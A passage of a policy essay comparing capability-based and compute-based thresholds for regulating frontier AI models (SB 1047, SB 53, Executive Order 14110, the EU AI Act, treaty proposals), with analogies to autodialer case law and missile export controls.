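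Even while proposing this limit, the committee doubted that developers could meet it. Under the bill, the original developer had to guarantee a model's safety against any fine-tuning up to nearly a third of the original compute. "It is not clear that this is possible," the committee wrote. It cited leaked specifications, which it warned might be unreliable, indicating that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. It also cited OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 samples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens. A third of 13 trillion is more than 4 trillion, so the developer would have to guarantee safety against fine-tuning runs up to about 20 million times larger than one that already changes the model's behaviour.

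The comparison somewhat overstates the problem. A hundred samples might change a model's tone or the format of its answers without teaching it anything dangerous. But the committee was right that the limit was very high. It was about four fifths of the compute Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model, enough to retrain a covered model from scratch. A developer could hardly test for everything someone might do with that much compute.

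The committee responded to its own doubts by proposing to let a state agency change the figures starting in 2027. It expected that as researchers learned how much initial compute produces harmful capabilities, they might also learn how much fine-tuning makes a safe model unsafe. But it planned to write that amount into the law as a single compute figure for all covered models, whatever their training data.

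### Why the exemption disappeared

The committee's amendments also removed the limited duty exemption, so every developer of a covered model would have to assess the model's risks. The committee's stated reasons had little to do with later modification.

One reason was that the bill allowed developers to claim the exemption before training, when there was no model to test. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, complained of a "perpetual catch-22", in which a developer needed the exemption to train a model but could get it only by training the model first. The committee quoted this complaint as a good explanation of the problem, but the Chamber had misread the bill. A developer without the exemption could still train its model under the required safeguards, test it, and claim the exemption afterwards.

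A developer could also qualify for the exemption before training, without any tests, if the planned model would be no more generally capable than a model that was already exempt, or than one below the threshold that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities. The planned model also had to score lower on all the relevant benchmarks. Mowshowitz thought this handled harmless models very well, because a developer behind the leaders only had to point to a stronger model that was already exempt.

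This route to the exemption is hard to reconcile with a concern about unlimited retraining. Under the widest standard, a large but lightly trained model shouldn't be exempt just because a smaller exempt model scores higher. The drafters evidently cared about what models could do at roughly their present level of training, even though their definition of modification covered much more.

The committee's other reason was that the whole bill rested on the idea that advanced models above a certain compute threshold are inherently risky, so it made "little sense" to exempt some of them. On this view, a developer's evidence about its model's capabilities could affect how it managed the risk, but not whether the law applied. The committee had in effect decided, as a matter of policy, that compute alone should determine coverage. It did not argue that nobody could prove that a model lacked a capability.

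Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who broadly supported the bill, regretted the change. Greenblatt had expected the exemption to matter in practice, because the first models above 10^26 FLOP would probably not be dangerous enough to need the bill's precautions. Greenblatt argued that removing the exemption would raise compliance costs without making anyone safer.

That is a fair criticism, and it shows that informed people thought a capability test could work. But Greenblatt wanted the test to have a training budget, and suggested counting only modifications that used less than 25% of the original compute and cost, and perhaps only methods that people would develop within two years. Greenblatt would also have accepted a budget as low as 2%, and would have opposed the bill if the authorities had refused exemptions to models like GPT-4, where testers could effectively rule out the danger.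 Greenblatt was therefore defending a test of reasonably elicitable capability, which gives little support to a standard with no limit.

Politics also shaped the bill. Until June, its performance clause extended it to models that matched a 10^26-FLOP model with less compute. The June 5 version replaced this clause with a requirement that training cost more than $100 million. The Institute for Law & AI reports that the amendments followed complaints that the bill would stifle innovation. It also points out that the cost requirement excluded the capable but cheaply trained models that the performance clause had brought in. Mowshowitz objected that the bill would now cover less and less as compute became cheaper. The change didn't require an argument about possible capability, because a high cost threshold was a simple way to reassure small companies.

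The limit on derivative models is therefore the best evidence for the argument. Critics identified unlimited retraining as the problem, and legislators responded by setting a limit, first as a share of compute and then as a fixed amount. Their removal of the exemption is weaker evidence, because a confusing rule about timing and a preference for covering all the largest models would be enough to explain it.

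### Reasonable care and the final text

In August Wiener amended the bill again. Calvin explains the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law, which requires the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. A developer that took such care would not break the law merely because someone later found a way to make its model dangerous.

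Under the August amendments, anyone who spent less than $10 million on compute to fine-tune a covered model would also have had no duties as a developer, and no agency could lower that minimum. At the illustrative price of $3 per chip hour, reaching the compute threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would cost about $50 million. The compute threshold was therefore harder to reach, and the $10 million minimum would have mattered only after prices had fallen by four fifths.

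Combined models needed a different solution. The final *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which both houses passed in late August, excluded harm caused by a covered model combined with other software if the covered model "did not materially contribute" to the other software's ability to cause the harm. This would protect developer A in Foster's example. The bill also excluded harm that the developer's own work had not caused or materially enabled. In Calvin's example, a criminal modifies a safe model but could just as easily have made a dangerous one from scratch. The original developer would not be liable because its model did not really help.

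These exclusions are close to what Foster had proposed, and they complicate the claim that a capability standard reduces to a number. Compute figures determined which models the bill covered and when responsibility passed to a new developer. But whether the original developer was liable for a particular harm depended on causation, which compute can't measure.

The final text still defined post-training modification as a change "by any means", and developers still had to explain how their tests dealt with such changes. But the phrase had much less effect than in April because it no longer helped determine which covered models were exempt. It now described something developers had to investigate with reasonable care.

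### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. His main objection in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) was to the thresholds. He argued that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, so even basic functions would face strict rules if a large system performed them. He did not mention later modification or the difficulty of proving that a model lacks a capability.

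The performance clause that legislators removed in June would have partly addressed this objection, because it covered models that matched the largest ones with less compute. But it measured general performance, so it would not have covered a small model that was good only at designing viruses. Removing the clause simplified the bill but made it rely more on compute and cost, and the governor rejected the bill because of that reliance.

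In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz disagreed with the governor's emphasis on use, arguing that the law has to make developers build these systems safely because nobody can enforce restrictions on what people do with them afterwards. Any law based only on use faces this difficulty, particularly once a developer has published a model's parameters. But the argument doesn't address Newsom's point about small models, which may need controls on development just as much as large ones.

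### SB 53

In 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, a narrower bill that became law and has been in force since January 2026. It defines frontier models by training compute, again with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and mainly requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the bill as it stood in July 2025. That version defined "dangerous capability" as a model's capacity to do things such as give expert-level help with a biological weapon, but used the definition only to describe the risks that developers had to report on. A developer had duties if it had trained, or begun to train, at least one broadly useful model with more than 10^26 FLOP. These duties applied regardless of test results, with no exemption for developers who could show that their models were harmless.

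The July version also left it to developers to explain how they decided when their changes to a model required a new assessment. This avoided the argument over 25% and 3 × 10^25 FLOP, because the original developer no longer had to give any assurance about what others might produce by retraining the model.

The bill allowed California's attorney general to update the definition of a large developer starting in 2027. The attorney general had to consider that developers should, if possible, be able to tell before training whether the law would apply to them, that the test should be simple, and that outsiders should be able to check the result. Training compute meets all three conditions fairly well, unlike a capability that might appear only after further training, which meets none. If the attorney general found that smaller developers could also create substantial catastrophic risks, the July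 version required a report to the legislature, which would have to pass a new law to cover those developers.

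## Capability definitions applied through compute in US federal and EU rules

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, defined the models of concern by what they could do but used training compute to decide which companies had to report. The order included numerical thresholds from the start, whereas California's legislators debated SB 1047 for months before setting one for later training.

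### The definition in Executive Order 14110

The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), sets five conditions for a "dual-use foundation model". The model must be trained on broad data, generally use self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels, as in next-token prediction), have "at least tens of billions of parameters", and be useful in a wide range of contexts. It must also perform at a high level, or be easy to modify so that it does, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety, such as helping non-experts build biological weapons or automatically finding and exploiting software flaws.

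The capability clause could only narrow the group of models that met the condition on parameters. The example model, with 70 billion parameters, is in that group. Qwen3-1.7B and DatologyAI's 8-billion-parameter model are too small to be in it, however well they might do on a hacking test.

The order doesn't specify who must find a modification easy, or how much it may cost. A $200 fine-tune is easy for almost anyone. A hobbyist couldn't afford to retrain the example model for $3 million, but a government could. A model still meets the definition if its developer has added safeguards to stop people from using the dangerous capability, such as making it refuse to help with cyberattacks.

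The example model scored 12 on the imaginary statute's hacking test and 41 after fine-tuning. An official applying this definition to it would have had to decide whether 41 was a "high" level of performance and whether a larger fine-tune would still be easy, but the reporting duties didn't depend on the answers.

### The test that companies actually faced

The order required the Commerce Department to set and update technical conditions for reporting. Until the department set them, companies had to report on any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. The example model would have needed about 240 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, 16 times as many as it was trained on. A model with 10 billion parameters would have needed about 1,700 trillion, so at this level of compute the separate condition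 on parameters hardly mattered.

The lower threshold for biology departs slightly from a pure compute rule, since developers of two models trained with the same compute could have different duties depending on the training data. It targeted specialised models that might be dangerous at a fraction of the usual scale. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that it may be hard to verify how much biological data went into a model, or to decide how much should count when a developer mixes it with other data.

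Owners of computing clusters also had to report if the machines were in a single data centre, had fast connections between them, and had a combined theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, a cluster with exactly that capacity would perform 10^26 operations in just under 12 days.

Another clause of the order comes closer to the widest standard. It called for American cloud companies to report when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large model with "potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". Commerce was also to set the technical conditions for this clause. Until then, a model would count as having these capabilities if it needed more than 10^26 operations and its developer trained it on a cluster above the reporting threshold. Since both conditions concerned only the computing used for training, a model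 trained entirely on recipes could have met them, and a perfect score on the hacking test would not have helped the example model qualify.

This is the closest example in the federal record of a phrase about possible capability being converted into a compute figure. But the order introduced the phrase and the figure together, so nobody had first tried to apply the phrase alone.

### The proposed rule and the revocation

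In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent reporting rule (Federal Register, 2024). Companies would have to notify the bureau every quarter if they had carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. The bureau would then send questions about matters such as safety tests and the security of the model's parameters, and the company would have 30 days to answer.

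The proposed rule copied the order's capability definition into its list of terms, but it required notification for "any AI model training run" above the threshold. The definition therefore affected what the bureau would ask about, not who had to notify it. A company with a large model would have had to report even if it had good evidence that the model was harmless, while a company with a smaller model it knew was dangerous would have had to report only if it also had a large cluster.

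The bureau had ten months after the order to develop a test based on capability, but it kept the 10^26 figure for models and asked for comments on it. For clusters, the only change it proposed was a higher networking speed. It planned to cover biological models in a separate survey.

It also had practical reasons to favor a high compute threshold. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology companies, and used this estimate to show that the rule wouldn't burden small businesses. It noted that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the model threshold.

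President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). His administration then began reviewing rules and other actions taken under the order, with instructions to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with its own AI policy.

### The European presumption and how to rebut it

The EU's AI Act also starts from capability. It places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", which mainly means those with "high-impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. "Recorded" suggests capabilities that models have shown rather than ones they might acquire, and the threshold rises as the leading models improve.

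Under the EU rules, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The Institute for Law & AI notes that exceeding this threshold is sufficient for classification but not necessary, whereas exceeding the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP was both. The European Commission can designate a model below the EU threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It considers seven criteria, including the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users.

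A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP may argue that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, as Orrick summarises them, the provider has the burden of rebutting the presumption of high-impact capabilities. This burden is much lighter than the impossible one a developer would face under the widest standard. The provider has to show that its model is less capable than the leading models, and ordinary benchmark results are relevant to that.

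Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. In a rebuttal, a provider of such a model could now cite more than two years of stronger competitors. This evidence would be irrelevant if the Act counted everything that unlimited further training could produce. If the Commission accepted the rebuttal, evidence about capability would override a compute figure, whereas the argument against the widest standard is that the opposite would happen under that standard.

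The rebuttal is harder to use before training is complete. Orrick points out that a provider may have to notify the Commission at that stage, when there is no finished model to test. The provider would then have to forecast the model's performance, usually from scaling laws, which take size and training data as inputs, so even its argument about capability may be based on compute.

Providers now have more reason to take classification seriously because the Commission's new enforcement powers include fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

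The Commission may change the threshold, but the Act has no formula for updating it automatically. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26 FLOP. The European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, with later updates) records that the EU amended the Act in 2026, but *Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) still lists the presumption at 10^25 FLOP as in force. The longer the threshold stays there, the more models it will cover that are far from the most advanced, and the more the right of rebuttal will matter.

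### Thresholds in treaty proposals

Proposals for international agreements rely on compute even more heavily. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. Four focus on verification methods and leave the threshold open. The other four, all from 2025, set numerical thresholds: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre.

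| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring above | Separate rule for post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None listed | None listed |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Ban above 10^23 FLOP |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence for modifications that increase capability |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | None listed |

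The highest compute threshold for a ban is a thousand times the lowest. The example model, trained with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, would be illegal under the proposal by Scher and colleagues but would fall below every training threshold in the other three.

The same proposal limits later training to 10^23 FLOP, which for the example model allows about 240 billion tokens of post-training, or 1.6% of the original compute. Exceeding the limit breaks the rule, so nobody has to work out what the original model might have become. Miotti and colleagues instead require a licence when a modification increases a model's capabilities. This is the only trigger in the table that isn't a compute figure, and somebody would have to measure or predict the increase to apply it.

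### Whether capability wording failed

These rules and proposals fit the claim that capability standards turn into compute figures, but they also fit a simpler explanation. Their drafters may have chosen compute because a company can estimate it before training and an inspector can check it afterwards. If so, they might have chosen it even if capability tests had worked perfectly.

The timing favours the simpler explanation. Both the American order and the AI Act included compute figures when they were adopted, so officials did not turn to compute after trying and failing to enforce the capability wording. The order also covered planned training, when there was no model to test. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* quotes a recital to the AI Act (one of the explanatory passages that precede its articles) as saying that providers allocate compute in advance and so can know before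 training ends whether they will reach the threshold.

The article gives other reasons for using compute that are unrelated to possible capability. Compute is expensive, so a high threshold spares small companies and academics. Developers also have a reason not to evade the threshold, because it is hard to reduce compute without making the model worse. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) similarly argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that compute is currently the best option for a clear, measurable and verifiable threshold that also tracks risk.

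Some of the record supports the view that capability wording works poorly as a trigger. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains why a law shouldn't depend on testing for dangerous capabilities alone, though it describes such testing as the obvious way to identify dangerous models. Scores change with small differences in prompting, and a model may have seen the test questions in training. There is no standard method, outsiders need extensive access to check the results, and developers can train a model to get whatever score suits them. The article adds that it is difficult to prove that a model lacks a capability and to allow for later improvements.

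Only the last two difficulties are specific to merely possible capability, since the others would also arise under a law that covered only demonstrated capability. Both main definitions were also limited. The American one included the word "easily", and the European one refers to recorded capabilities. They are therefore indirect evidence about the widest standard, showing that legislators may use compute to apply even a narrower capability definition. A wider one would be no easier to test before training.

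Compute is also harder to check than its supporters sometimes suggest. Its advantage of being known before training is better established than its ease of verification. Ansari's study of hardware controls found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on companies to report their own figures and had no independent technical means of verifying them. Secret training is another problem for a treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably spot data centres with about 10,000 H100 chips or more, if nobody is trying to hide them. A facility of that size, running at half its peak speed, could train the example model in about two weeks.

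### A later order with no compute figure

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs US agencies to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and decide what level of capability makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes the determination. The order does not mention any amount of compute or number of parameters.

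Under a voluntary framework, developers can ask the government whether a model they are working on qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order says it does not authorise any compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

A government can define a class of models by capability without using compute, at least in one area and for a voluntary scheme. A developer that disagrees can decline to take part, and doesn't have to prove that its model lacks a capability. As the Congressional Research Service observes, the order leaves "covered frontier model" undefined, and gave the agencies until 1 August 2026 to work out the details. The order doesn't specify how hard the testers should try, or whether they should fine-tune the model first. But a benchmark has to be run on an actual model, so the order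 is about demonstrated or reasonably elicitable capability.

The same report also mentions a compulsory measure, in which the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model that showed advanced cyber capabilities. Officials could act on those capabilities because the model had already demonstrated them. Under the 2023 order, companies had to know whether to report before they had trained anything. That difference in timing explains the order's use of compute at least as well as any failure of its capability wording does.

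## How "capacity" and "capable of" fared in robocall law and missile controls

No court ever had to interpret the capability wording in Executive Order 14110. American courts have spent years interpreting similar wording in a much older law, which restricts calls from equipment with the "capacity" to work as an autodialer, and they rejected a broad reading of it. Governments that control missile exports have relied on the words "capable of" for even longer and still use them.

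### Every smartphone as an autodialer

Under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, an autodialer is equipment that has the "capacity" to store or produce phone numbers using a random or sequential number generator, and to dial those numbers. According to the Supreme Court's decision in *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021), Congress thought these machines were harmful because they could call emergency lines at random or tie up every line in an office. Calling a cell phone with an autodialer is generally illegal unless the owner has agreed. The person called can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the caller knowingly broke the law.

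In 2015 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which writes rules under the Act, decided that a device's capacity included functions that a software change could add. It argued that if only present functions counted, hardly any modern equipment would be an autodialer and the Act would protect almost nobody. But the commission required "more than a theoretical potential" that somebody could modify the device, so a rotary-dial phone didn't count. As written, this standard was narrower than the widest standard for AI, which counts every modification.

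Ajit Pai, a commissioner who voted against the decision, replied in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Ajit Pai* (2015) that a one-gallon bucket doesn't have the capacity to hold two gallons just because someone could enlarge it. Likewise, he said, the football stadium in Green Bay, Wisconsin, had 80,000 seats, so it did not yet have the capacity to seat all 104,000 of the city's residents. Pai also argued that Congress had written about equipment that "has" the capacity, and could have added "or could have" if it meant to include later changes.

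The commission called the stadium comparison inapt because people can often modify dialing equipment remotely, without the cost of building anything. Pai thought this missed the point, since someone asked for a stadium's capacity would not start by working out how cheaply it could add benches. Pai is right about how people use the word "capacity", but the commission was right that the cost of a change matters to a regulator, and the court that overturned its decision agreed on this point.

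The larger problem was the number of devices covered, since almost anyone can download an app that makes automatic calls. In Pai's example, Jim gets Jane's number from a friend and texts her from his smartphone to suggest lunch, and Jane can then sue him for $500. The commission answered that it had no evidence of people suing their friends and relatives over such texts. Pai replied that nobody had yet thought the law allowed such suits.

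### How much work the device needs

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, set aside the commission's interpretation in *ACA International v. FCC* (2018). It reasoned that if capacity includes any function an app could add, then every smartphone is an autodialer. An owner could then owe $500 for an unwanted call without ever having downloaded such an app. Congress was trying to control hundreds of thousands of telemarketers, but the commission's reading would have applied the law to hundreds of millions of ordinary callers.

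The court didn't simply adopt the opposite view, that only a device's present ability counts. It observed that almost any idea of capacity involves some future state and some act that brings it about. A dialing machine that is switched off can't call anyone, but it would be odd to say that it lacks the capacity. Calling a capacity "present" or "potential" therefore does little to decide whether it counts. The court thought it more useful to ask how much must be done to the device before it can work as an autodialer, which could range from "the simple flipping of a switch" to "a top-to-bottom reconstruction of the equipment".

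This is nearly the same as asking for a device's cost to capability. For the example model, a $200 fine-tune is closer to the switch, while a $3 million retraining run is closer to the reconstruction. The widest standard for AI counts the model as capable in both cases.

Smartphones fit the court's test awkwardly, though, because downloading an app takes a minute, which is closer to flipping a switch than to rebuilding a phone. If effort had been the only consideration, the commission might have won, but its reading failed because it covered so many harmless devices. An AI standard that allows a generous budget for further training could fail for the same reason, even if every modification within that budget were easy.

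### Features already there and features somebody must add

Three months later another appeals court, the Second Circuit, dealt with this problem in *King v. Time Warner Cable Inc* (Lynch, 2018). Time Warner's automatic system had called Araceli King 163 times about another customer's debt. A trial judge, relying on the FCC's broad reading, found the company liable for the 153 calls it made after she withdrew her consent, and tripled the damages to $1,500 a call, or $229,500 in total.

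Judge Gerard Lynch, writing for the appeals court, wrote that a device counts as an autodialer if it already has the features of one, even if the caller wasn't using them, but not if it would need new features. A feature that only needs to be switched on therefore counts, but an app that nobody has downloaded doesn't, however easy it would be to get.

Lynch compared this with hiring an engineer. An employer who wants someone with the capacity to do certain engineering work won't consider applicants who might get a degree one day, but may well consider a qualified engineer who needs some instruction first. This resembles the difference between a model that needs to learn the whole subject and one that needs a few worked examples.

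The judge also looked at what Congress had intended. Business groups had asked it to regulate the "use" of autodialing functions instead of the capacity for them, and a House committee had refused. The committee knew that "capacity" might cover ordinary office computers, but said this would do no harm because the bill restricted only the active use of such equipment to deliver recorded sales calls. Lynch pointed out that the committee had overlooked another part of its own bill, which restricted calls to cell phones whether or not they used a recording. An AI law that defines capability broadly and relies on another clause to limit the effect could repeat this mistake unless that clause covers every duty that uses the definition.

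The appeals court sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether Time Warner's system was an autodialer. The trial court had to find out what the system could do when it called King, and what changes it would have needed in order to do more. An engineer could answer both questions by examining the system. The answers would not have mattered if the test had counted anything the system could be rebuilt to do.

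Lynch's distinction is harder to apply to AI. A technician can list the programs on a phone, but nobody can list the skills in a model's parameters. When further training greatly improved Google's Gemma in Qu's experiment, the test scores alone didn't show how much of the skill the model already had. A court that tried to follow *King* would have to decide whether fine-tuning had switched on a feature or added one.

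Another of Lynch's arguments also applies poorly to AI. He wrote that a broad reading of "capacity" was unnecessary because a device with only theoretical potential has to acquire the actual ability before it can cause the problem Congress wanted to prevent. This is convincing for robocalls, since courts can penalize a caller after an illegal call. But if a developer has published an AI model's parameters, someone who buys computing time could add a dangerous capability in private, and the first sign of it might be a serious attack. That is a reason for an AI law to cover at least some later modifications, which *King* excludes entirely.

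### What the Supreme Court left undecided

Noah Duguid kept getting texts from Facebook about attempts to log in to an account, although he had never had one. Facebook's system stored his number and texted it automatically, but it didn't generate numbers at random or in sequence. Duguid argued that storing and dialing numbers was enough to make it an autodialer. In 2021 the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that an autodialer must have the capacity to use a random or sequential number generator to store or produce numbers.

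Like the D.C. Circuit, the justices worried about cell phones. Shanor reports in *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban* that they feared Duguid's definition "would capture virtually all modern cell phones", whose owners might then face penalties for speed dialing or sending automatic replies. But they decided only what an autodialer has to do, not when a device has the capacity to do it, as the Congressional Research Service's *What Is an Autodialer (Part II)?* (2021) pointed out a few weeks later.

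Lower courts have disagreed about how to fill that gap. According to the law firm Wyrick, a court in Arizona ruled that the main issue is what the equipment has the capacity to do, whether or not the caller used that capacity. According to another firm, Troutman, a Michigan court held that unused capacity was not enough, because otherwise companies would be liable merely for having such a system.

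The Third Circuit's ruling in *Panzarella v. Navient Solutions, Inc.* (Rendell, 2022) shows that a system's capacity can depend on which devices count as part of it. Navient, a student loan company, had called the mother and brother of a borrower who had fallen behind on his payments. Its dialing software relied on a Microsoft database server that could generate random and sequential ten-digit numbers, although Navient had filled it with numbers from its own records. The trial judge treated the server as separate from the dialing system. The appeals court disagreed, because the Act covers "equipment", which can include several devices that work together.

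Reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case had the same problem when they couldn't tell whether "the model" included its tools. A model will have more capabilities under a law that defines it to include everything attached to it than under one that includes only its parameters.

Navient won anyway. The majority held that a call must use the equipment's capacity to be an autodialer, not just come from equipment that has it, as the law firm Goodwin (2022) explains. Navient's calls had not used that capacity. This requirement makes the exact meaning of "capacity" less important, but it works only because the Act penalises calls. A law that limits which AI models a company may train or release has to apply before anybody misuses them.

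Few plaintiffs now bring autodialer cases. Most have turned to other parts of the Act, such as the rules on recorded messages and do-not-call lists, according to Steptoe (2026). TCPAWorld's *Not an Autodialer* (2026) reports that lawsuits under the Act have risen sharply this year while autodialer cases are near a record low. The FCC couldn't easily revive these cases by redefining "autodialer", because the Supreme Court ruled in 2025 that trial courts in private lawsuits don't have to follow the FCC's interpretations of the Act.

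Many companies now use predictive dialers, which call targeted lists of people. Shanor notes that under the narrow reading, the autodialer ban no longer covers these dialers unless they play a recorded voice. The FCC had warned that the law might become almost useless against modern equipment, and it was largely right about this part of the law. Pai's answer was that if telemarketers have given up random dialing, Congress got what it asked for. Defenders of a broad AI standard similarly fear that a narrow one would miss techniques that don't exist yet. The Supreme Court's view was that Congress should update the law when technology changes, and an AI law could let an agency do so more quickly.

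### Rockets that can carry 500 kg

The Missile Technology Control Regime's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) lists the goods whose export 35 governments have agreed to control. The strictest category includes complete rockets and drones "capable of" carrying at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. The regime's founders chose these thresholds in 1987 because a simple nuclear warhead weighed roughly 500 kg and 300 km was the distance that would matter in a compact region.

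The annex distinguishes several terms that people often treat as synonyms. Equipment is "specially designed" for a missile only if it has no other use. It is "designed or modified" for a missile if it was given properties that suit it to that purpose, even if it has other uses. The annex's example is a titanium-coated pump made for a missile, which could also handle corrosive liquids in a factory. "Capable of" is the broadest term and covers anything suitable for a purpose, even if nobody configured, modified or specified it for that purpose. For example, any memory circuit that meets military specifications is "capable of" operating in a guidance system.

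A rocket can be capable of carrying a warhead even if its maker built it to launch satellites, but it has to be suitable without modification. The definition of range works in the same way. Range is the furthest the system can travel given its design, with full tanks, on the best trajectory and with no wind. Operating restrictions don't reduce it, so a government can't bring a rocket under the limit by promising to fly it only 200 km. (Executive Order 14110 similarly ignored safeguards that made a model refuse dangerous requests.) But the definition doesn't count any range the rocket could gain from a design change, such as a longer fuel tank.

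Governments must also consider that a rocket can trade payload for range. A simple calculation shows why:

speed = exhaust speed × ln(mass at launch / mass after burning the fuel)

range ≈ speed² / g

Here ln is the natural logarithm and g is gravitational acceleration, 9.81 metres per second squared. The second formula assumes the best launch angle, and both formulas leave out air resistance and some smaller effects.

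Suppose a manufacturer advertises a rocket that carries 800 kg. The empty rocket weighs 1,500 kg, it holds 2,400 kg of fuel, and the exhaust leaves the engine at 2,200 metres per second. With the advertised load, its mass is 4,700 kg at launch and 2,300 kg when the fuel has gone, so it reaches about 1,570 metres per second and flies 252 km. With a load of 500 kg, the same rocket reaches about 1,730 metres per second and flies 307 km. It therefore meets both limits for the strictest category, even though its range with the advertised load seems to put it outside.

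The missile rule can be about potential and still be workable because governments want to control the ability to carry a heavy object a long way, and a few measurable quantities determine whether a rocket can do that. An expert can estimate these quantities from the rocket's dimensions and engine, or check them against a test flight. A rocket's mass, fuel and engine largely determine what it can carry, but AI models of the same size can differ greatly in what they have learned.

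The numbers are still proxies for the danger. A rocket outside the strictest category could carry a warhead lighter than 500 kg, and the annex also lists rockets with a range of at least 300 km in a less restricted category, with no minimum payload. The strictest category also includes some harmless items, as it explicitly covers satellite launchers, research rockets and reconnaissance drones.

There are few enough of these that governments can consider each export separately, but large drones have strained the system. In 2020 the United States announced that it would treat drones slower than 800 km per hour as part of the less restricted category, even if they met both limits.

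### "Capable of" and "designed to be capable of"

The UN Security Council changed its capability test for Iranian missiles by adding the words "designed to be". Resolution 1929, from 2010, prohibited Iran from any activity related to ballistic missiles "capable of delivering nuclear weapons". Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 nuclear agreement, only "called upon" Iran to avoid activity related to missiles "designed to be capable of delivering nuclear weapons".

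Iran continued to test missiles. In 2016 the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that the missiles it had recently launched were "inherently capable" of delivering nuclear weapons. The European governments later supported this argument with the missile regime's figures of 500 kg and 300 km. Iran replied that it had designed its missiles for conventional warheads. Russia supported Iran, arguing that the figures had no bearing on what the missiles were designed for and that a call to refrain was not a ban.

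The new wording favours Iran's reading, since there would have been little reason to add "designed to be" before "capable of" if the meaning stayed the same. But the added words made the rule much harder to apply. Experts can work out how far a missile could carry 500 kg without knowing its designers' intentions. To show that the designers had a nuclear warhead in mind, a government would need documents, witnesses or revealing details of the missile itself. Resolution 1929 contained no figures either, so even its simpler wording depended on governments accepting numbers from elsewhere.

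The call in resolution 2231 expired in October 2023. In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany began the procedure for restoring earlier UN sanctions. They say that resolution 1929 has been back in force since 28 September 2025. Iran, Russia and China reject this and say that resolution 2231 ended on 18 October 2025.

### Rockets, phones and AI models

The missile rule suggests that a law can regulate potential capability if a measurable quantity predicts it well and the law doesn't catch too many harmless things. The FCC's rule failed the second condition because nearly everyone owned a phone that could run an autodialing app. For AI, the first condition depends on whether compute predicts a model's capabilities as well as payload and range describe a missile. The second depends partly on where the threshold is. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP affects a few large companies, which makes it more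 like the missile rule than the FCC's. A law that covered every model the size of the example model would affect many more.

The FCC excluded purely theoretical potential, and the missile regime considers a rocket's existing design, so neither precedent is a rule about merely possible capability in the widest sense. The two rules are broad for different reasons. The missile regime ignores the maker's intent, which is easy when the equipment's performance is measurable. The FCC tried to count capabilities that other people might add later, which made its rule depend on all the software that anyone could write.

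In some ways, a general-purpose AI model is more like the memory circuit than the rocket, because the circuit suits a guidance system but also has many other uses. The missile regime limits its reach over such items by listing particular parts and their specifications. It also exempts most software that is on general sale or that anyone may freely copy. An AI law couldn't simply borrow that exemption, because it would exempt models whose parameters anyone can download, which are the easiest for others to modify.

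## Where possible capability and compute give different answers

Parameter count and training compute determine an AI model's possible capabilities much less fully than mass and fuel determine a rocket's range. Two models can match on both and still need very different amounts of further training to learn the same thing. Since 2025, several research groups have built such pairs, usually by leaving one subject out of one model's training data. If a capability standard adds anything to a size or compute threshold, it should distinguish between the models in these pairs, which the threshold would treat alike.

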